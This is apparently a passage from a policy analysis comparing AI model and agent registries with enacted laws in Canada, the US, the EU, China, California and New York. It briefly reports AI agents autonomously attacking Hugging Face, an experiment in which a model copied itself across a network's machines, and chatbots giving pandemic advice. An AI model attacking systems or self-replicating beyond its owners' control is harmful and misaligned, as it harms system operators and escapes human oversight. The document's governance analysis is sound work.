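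Some months later, a second developer reports that its similar model gives substantial help to someone making a pathogen. Registry staff ask the first developer whether it has tested for this. It hasn't, and new tests find the same problem. The registry suspends the entry, the hospital's next check fails, and the hospital must stop using the model or face a penalty.

The hospital loses the tool along with every other user, even though it was doing nothing dangerous. Hadfield does not say who would order a suspension, what evidence they would need, or whether a hospital would get time to switch to another system. Those rules would matter a great deal once essential services relied on a few models.

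Suppose the developer had registered an open-weight model and published it, and the hospital had downloaded a copy to its own servers. The registry could suspend the model's entry, but the hospital's copy would still run. A law-abiding hospital might stop using it if the law covered internal use, but Hadfield leaves open whether it would. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will not check the registry. Other people may also have fine-tuned the model and passed it on under new names, so even a careful buyer might not recognise it.

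The off-switch would still have some effect on cloud companies that sell access to the open model, because their customers would have to check whether it is registered, but it could not recall copies of the model. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that an open model has no single point where access can be cut off, and argue that regulators should therefore hold it to a higher standard when verifying its safety before release. Their registry deliberately omits safety requirements of this kind.

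Hadfield plays down the problem by stating that open-weight models are currently "considerably smaller than GPT4". This doesn't hold for training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, in FLOP, as six times a model's parameters times its training tokens. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues report that Meta trained it on about 16 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

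Llama 3.1 would fall below the 2024 report's general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the 2023 threshold also depended on capabilities, and DeepSeek's open-weight model of early 2025 was more advanced than GPT-4. A registry with a threshold near GPT-4's level would have to deal with open-weight models from the start.

### Whether compute is the right measure

Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 white paper and then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

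*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways a capable model can stay under a compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, let a model do more computation while it answers, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the original compute. Algorithms also improve, as the white paper noted, and McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need a sixth to an eighth as much in two years.

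Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as one tool among many, to be supplemented by capability tests. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and other ways to choose which models to examine. The 2024 registry design partly follows this approach, with a separate test for high-risk fields and advice to keep revising its thresholds.

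Hadfield answers that the threshold only has to show where the government's knowledge ends. This defends disclosure well, because uncertainty about what large models can do is a reason to collect information on them. The argument is weaker for small models trained on a larger model's outputs, because officials may know just as little about those. It also does not justify suspension, which requires evidence that a model is dangerous, not just that it is large.

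### Skill, secrecy and the burden on buyers

Cuéllar co-wrote a detailed critique of registration the year after calling for it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns that a register could run into problems with the volume of entries, evasion and coordination between agencies. Disclosures in general are useful only to agencies with the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information.

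They also question whether AI rules always address the right cause of harm. In a widely reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots gave students advice on how to start a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar advice on Wikipedia. They suggest that controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better. Their comparison covers chatbots from 2023, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2026, but an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials.

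Hadfield expects the registry to build the missing expertise by giving officials a reason to hire specialists and a steady supply of information for them to study. McKernon and colleagues would keep the work inside government for the same reason. This is plausible if the agency has enough money to compete for staff, but without it the agency may collect information that nobody there can interpret.

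Even expert staff would have trouble checking an entry without access to the model or its training data. They could compare the stated compute with the developer's hardware and training time, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the developer had left out an embarrassing test result. Large penalties would deter such omissions only if there were some chance of discovery, for example through a whistleblower.

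A register would also be an attractive target for spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They try to limit the damage from a breach by asking developers for less detail, such as an outline of the architecture too general for a rival to copy, but officials would then learn less from the register. Because the entries would be confidential, researchers outside government could not use them to check developers' claims. Guha and colleagues warn that registration may undermine independent evaluation.

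Buyers need to check only models above the threshold, but a hospital, for example, cannot measure how much compute a supplier used. The 2024 report expects suppliers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or does not need to be. Large customers can insist on this guarantee and sue if it is false. Small businesses would depend on standard terms and the public search page. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot, so the check would have most effect in sales between businesses.

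### Registering AI agents

Registering AI agents is instead meant to give people somebody to sue, since a court can hear a claim only against a defendant over whom it has authority.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe two ways to ensure that there is someone to sue over an AI agent's actions. The law could require each agent to have a registered person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and somebody who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it does. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, that can sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize, or a successful claimant would collect nothing.

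In August 2026 Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators to discuss such infrastructure. The previous month, OpenAI agents had autonomously attacked Hugging Face. Investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that the source of a future attack could be harder to find.

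Under the workshop's design, an agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a responsible person or company and gives it an identifier that, somewhat like a licence plate, does not reveal who is responsible. The registry also holds a profile of the agent, including the models it runs on, the tests those models have undergone and what the agent has authority to do.

If such an agent orders freight for a furniture maker, the freight company can ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that it has an identifier, or ask for details from its profile, depending on how much money is at stake. If nobody pays, the company can obtain the furniture maker's name from the registry through due legal process.

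This design would require no new law or government agency, because companies could begin with existing technical standards. But it also makes verification optional, whereas the model registry relies on a legal duty to check. Someone who sends an agent to break into a computer system has no reason to register it, and the victim never gets the chance to ask for an identifier.

In restating the registry proposal, Hadfield explains that private registries can manage relations between their members and the parties to a transaction, but that public registration is needed to deal with harm to outsiders. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further and would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Their system uses protocols developed by a company, Nooriam. They concede that any such scheme reduces harm only in proportion to the share of agents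 that register.

They cite an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Such a copy has no responsible owner. Requiring businesses to refuse unregistered agents could keep it from buying computing power or selling its work, but not from running on machines it had already taken over.

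## How enacted laws compare with the two proposals

On 29 January 2024, six months after the registry essay appeared, Hadfield presented its central idea to the Canadian House of Commons industry committee, which was studying Bill C-27. The bill combined a reform of privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a general AI law. The transcript (House of Commons, 2024) is dated 11 January because the committee began meeting 106 that day and then suspended it.

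### Hadfield's testimony

Hadfield, who appeared in a personal capacity, urged Parliament to pass AIDA soon but said that, like product safety law, it dealt only with harm to individuals. It did not address what happens to financial markets, elections or courts when large numbers of AI systems act in them at once. She wanted the bill's main category, "high-impact systems", to include AI likely to cause such systemic harm in any field. She also wanted a mandatory registry of large models, either in AIDA or in a separate law.

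The original bill left most of its detail to later regulations. In November 2023 the industry minister proposed moving key requirements into the bill itself, which Hadfield thought would make it outdated. But regulations would take at least two years to write, and companies needed to know what the law required of them in the meantime. Hadfield suggested regulatory markets, which use licensed private regulators, and safe harbours, which are temporary guidelines that protect companies that follow them from legal penalties. For example, a company could use facial recognition without legal penalty once an approved tester had confirmed that the system was equally accurate for different groups of people.

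Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois member, asked what companies would have to file and whether they might see the registry as a threat to their business. Hadfield described much the same disclosures as the essay does and said that only governments would see them. She did not tell the committee about buyer verification, which was meant to enforce the duty to disclose.

### Objections from other witnesses

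Todd Bailey is general counsel of Scale AI, a Canadian body that supports industrial AI projects. He told the same meeting that rules for the largest models were misguided. Smaller models can be better at narrow tasks, and Bailey thought they could cause some of the same harms, or worse. He also expected developers to build models just below any size threshold, much as liquor stores in the American South gather just outside counties that ban alcohol.

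Both points are weaknesses of a registry based only on size. The 2024 registry design partly addresses the first by setting a much lower compute threshold for models trained on high-risk subjects. How much the second matters depends on what developers gain by staying below a threshold. Few would give up the advantages of a larger model to avoid filing a confidential form, though some might to avoid needing a licence.

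Bailey also suspected big technology companies of stoking fear to get rules that keep out smaller rivals. That argument is stronger against certification, which he was discussing at the time, than against registration, because a registry of the largest models places no requirements on companies that build only small ones.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, worried by contrast that AIDA applied too late. It covered systems that a company made available for use, but somebody could steal a powerful model while its developer was still testing it. The 2024 registry design has the same gap because it doesn't require registration until release.

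Two days later, Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal member, put Hadfield's point about systemic harm to two other Toronto academics. The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot recommended learning from aviation, which has a thorough process for reporting faults (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of information, replied that everybody notices when a plane crashes, while the damage from a faulty digital system is scattered and hard to analyse. The registry has the same difficulty, because officials could learn from it that a model exists but not what thousands of copies of it are doing to a market.

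Garon raised the registry again on 7 February, when Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified. His version went further than Hadfield's by also requiring developers to assess their models' risks and file a plan to reduce them. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024), Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services answered that a registry would not be effective, since the only way to find out whether a model suits a particular use is to test it in that use. That is a good reason not to treat registration as proof of safety, but it doesn't address Hadfield's purpose, which was to let the government know which large models exist.

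Like Hadfield, Rachel Curran of Meta preferred the original, more flexible bill to the minister's amendments, because it would have let Canada adopt the rules its allies were still negotiating.

### Canada after AIDA

AIDA never became law. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025 (Baker McKenzie, *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation*, 2026), and the government elected that April did not revive it.

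In June 2026 the Canadian government released a new AI strategy and a privacy bill, among other measures (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). It also introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). The privacy bill, C-36, deals partly with automated decisions, but Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expects it to do little for transparency in that area before 2030. His *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes a separate law that would make AI companies publish their safety policies and disclose the works in their training data.

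The government's consultation on transparency, which ran from July to September 2026, came closer to Hadfield's concerns. The Government of Canada (2026) asked how to improve information about AI systems' capabilities, track serious incidents and follow what AI agents do. One option is to make developers publish standard documents like the "model cards" that some already issue, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*. Unlike Hadfield's registry, which would inform officials, these documents would inform the public. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules* that the government was not yet suggesting any specific measure when the consultation opened. The law firm Miller Thomson lists possible outcomes that range from legislation to voluntary codes.

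Resistance to a general AI law remains strong. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who had criticised AIDA, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in June 2026 that contract talks sometimes stopped altogether when the parties could not agree on who would bear the risks that laws like AIDA create (*Evidence, Number 041*, 2026). His testimony is relevant to buyer verification, which would add a term to many contracts. A guarantee that a model is registered should be easier to agree on than a division of liability, though foreign suppliers might still resent a rule that only Canada had.

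Even Sookman makes an exception for increasingly autonomous frontier systems that could cause catastrophes. In *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman, 2026), he points to laws in California and New York that deal with such risks. Canada currently has no registry of large models and no general AI statute.

### The American order of 2023

Hadfield told the Canadian committee that the White House had "partially adopted" the registry, referring to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry, to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department.

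The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a powerful foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights and the results of red-team tests. The duty went further than the registry in one respect, because officials would learn about a model before its developer had trained it.

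The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. Those reports would have helped officials notice who had failed to file, because officials could ask about any cluster that was large enough to train a frontier model but whose users had not reported one.

However, the order set no safety standard that a model had to meet, gave officials no power to suspend one and put no duty on buyers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly were right that a government could start collecting this information without new legislation. But a president can also revoke such an order without legislation, and this one lasted only fifteen months, which is too short for a registry that buyers and suppliers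 are supposed to build into their contracts.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, its name for foundation models, since August 2025. Most developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-weight models.

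Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine developers and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

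The EU AI Act combines a notification much like registration with duties that resemble the standards in the 2023 white paper. Developers don't have to wait for permission to release a model, so the Act doesn't amount to licensing. On secrecy, the final Act is closer to the registry essay than the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was, because that draft included a public database. Under the final Act, the Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but the technical documentation goes to regulators.

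China's rules apply according to what a service does and who can use it. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice developers do this before launch, and the assessment includes testing which questions the model refuses to answer. The rules set no compute threshold and exempt models that a company uses only internally, however powerful.

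Filing in China therefore works much like licensing, and it serves political censorship as well as safety. But China has come closest to buyer verification. In 2024 the regulator told companies that build apps on a filed model to display the model's name and filing number. Users can check whether the model is on the public list, though the law does not require them to, and the regulator can look for apps that show no number.

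### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a report about it by the time of release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law's definition of such a risk, quoted by Sookman, includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

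California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The registry proposals handle these risks poorly because they rely on buyers. However, California lets each developer write its own framework. The state can fine a company that breaks the law but cannot order it to withdraw a model.

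New York has the closest American equivalent to a register. The governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought the act's main definitions into line with California's. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its owners and someone to contact.

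New York will register developers, whereas Hadfield wanted to register models. The office won't be able to tell from the statement alone how many models a company has or what they can do, so it will have to get that information from the developer's published framework and from safety incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Customers will have no duty to check whether the developer has filed.

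The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked for draft legislation to override them. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself.

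The US government has also relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models for testing before and after release. Officials can learn more about a model from such testing than from a registry entry, but only if its developer agrees to it.

### The rules side by side

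| Regime | Who files | Trigger | When | Who sees it | Safety standard | Buyers must check | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper's licence | Developer | Possible severe danger | Before training or release | Not specified | Yes | No | Yes |
| National registry | Developer | Size and capabilities | Before release | Government; the public can check registration | No | Yes | Yes, by ending or suspending registration |
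| US order, 2023–25 | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | From planning onwards | Government | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Developer | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation | Within two weeks of meeting or expecting to meet the threshold | Regulators; public list of models | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Provider of a public service | Influence on public opinion | Before launch, in practice | Regulator; public list of services | Yes | No, but apps display a filing number | Yes |
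| California SB 53 | Developer | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | By release, then continuing | Public reports; confidential incident and internal-use reports | Developer writes its own | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developer | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Before operating in the state | State office; public framework | Developer writes its own | No | No |

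### Two models compared

A developer that trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold, must notify the Commission if it offers the model in Europe, though it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The California and New York laws would not cover the model, and the 2023 order would not have covered it either. In China, the developer's obligations would depend on the service it offered.

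Under the registry essay, the developer would probably have to register the model, since its training compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is higher than outside estimates for GPT-4. The answer is less clear under the 2024 design, because the model is below the general compute threshold but could still meet the test for training data. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model with about 83 billion parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens, which is enough data to require registration.

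A model can also cross a threshold after its initial training. California counts fine-tuning and other later training towards a model's training compute, so another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would bring this model's total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model under state law.

A second model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed every compute threshold in the table. But a start-up with $100 million in revenue that developed it would not have to publish a safety framework in California or file a disclosure statement in New York. California would still require a report at release. The registry has no exemption for small companies, because the government can know as little about their models as about those of large companies.

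### Resemblance and influence

The similarities don't show that either proposal shaped these laws. The 2023 order cites neither the white paper nor the registry essay, and Hadfield says "partially adopted" without giving evidence of how the adoption came about. The white paper suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold before the order used it, but a shared round number is weak evidence that the order borrowed it. The order may instead have influenced the 2024 registry design, since the design's compute thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²³ match the order's.

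China published its measures on 13 July 2023, one day after the essay appeared, and the European Parliament had already approved its database proposal in June.

The registry essay has a better documented connection to California's law, through its co-author Cuéllar. He co-led the expert group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025, and the governor's announcement of SB 53 presented the law as a response to that report. The group recommended public transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The law relies mainly on publication and does not create a registry.
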